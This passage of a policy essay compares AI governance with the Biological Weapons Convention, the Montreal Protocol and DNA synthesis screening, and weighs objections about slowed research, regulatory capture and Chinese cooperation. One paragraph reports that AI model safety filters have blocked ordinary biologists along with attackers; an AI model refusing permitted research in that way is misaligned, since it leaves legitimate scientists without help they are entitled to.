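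The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. It helped to make these weapons disreputable, and no government now openly claims to have them. But the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Negotiations on verification collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared that they would expose commercial secrets. Dangerous AI research, like biology, is hard to inspect because it looks like legitimate work and companies want to keep it secret. An unverified ban on such research could discourage honest developers while a determined state carried on.

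The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success. It has phased out almost all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and scientists expect the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and they were able to develop substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists could also check compliance by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned chemical had risen. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

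AI development is also concentrated in a few companies, but they have no safe substitute to sell with the same benefits, which makes the Montreal Protocol a weaker guide for AI in general. It is a better guide for DNA screening, because suppliers can keep selling the same product, the check is already available, and access to the American market can take the place of the protocol's trade restrictions.

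### Slower research, larger companies and China

Critics say rules will slow useful research. This is a fair objection to filters on AI models, which have blocked ordinary biologists as well as attackers. It is a weaker objection to DNA screening, because legitimate researchers can still order what they need after a check. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says it is not intended to impede basic or applied research, but only experience can show whether it does. Officials could publish how many projects each rule delays and for how long, and change the rules that cause long delays but add little protection.

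Another objection is that rules entrench large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks of DNA screening policy. The heads of AI companies can also easily support a duty that falls on DNA suppliers. However, the leaders of some of those suppliers want the duty too, because companies that screen now have to compete with others that avoid the cost. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a rule for everyone would help the industry. A small supplier can buy screening software instead of writing its own. For AI models, lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable systems.

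In public, China has lately been more open to limits on AI than the United States, which weakens the last objection, that rules are pointless if China ignores them. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said AI must always remain under human control, while Trump wanted to keep it "exactly where it is", The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* reported. Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He may be partly right about the motive, since a country that is behind gains from a slower race, but the same motive could make China willing to accept checks on its own developers in exchange for checks on American ones.

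Several measures help even if China does not cooperate. American DNA screening makes it harder to order a dangerous sequence in the United States, and safer warning procedures make a mistaken American launch less likely. Limits on openly released models depend much more on Chinese cooperation, because people anywhere can download a Chinese model that has no such limits.
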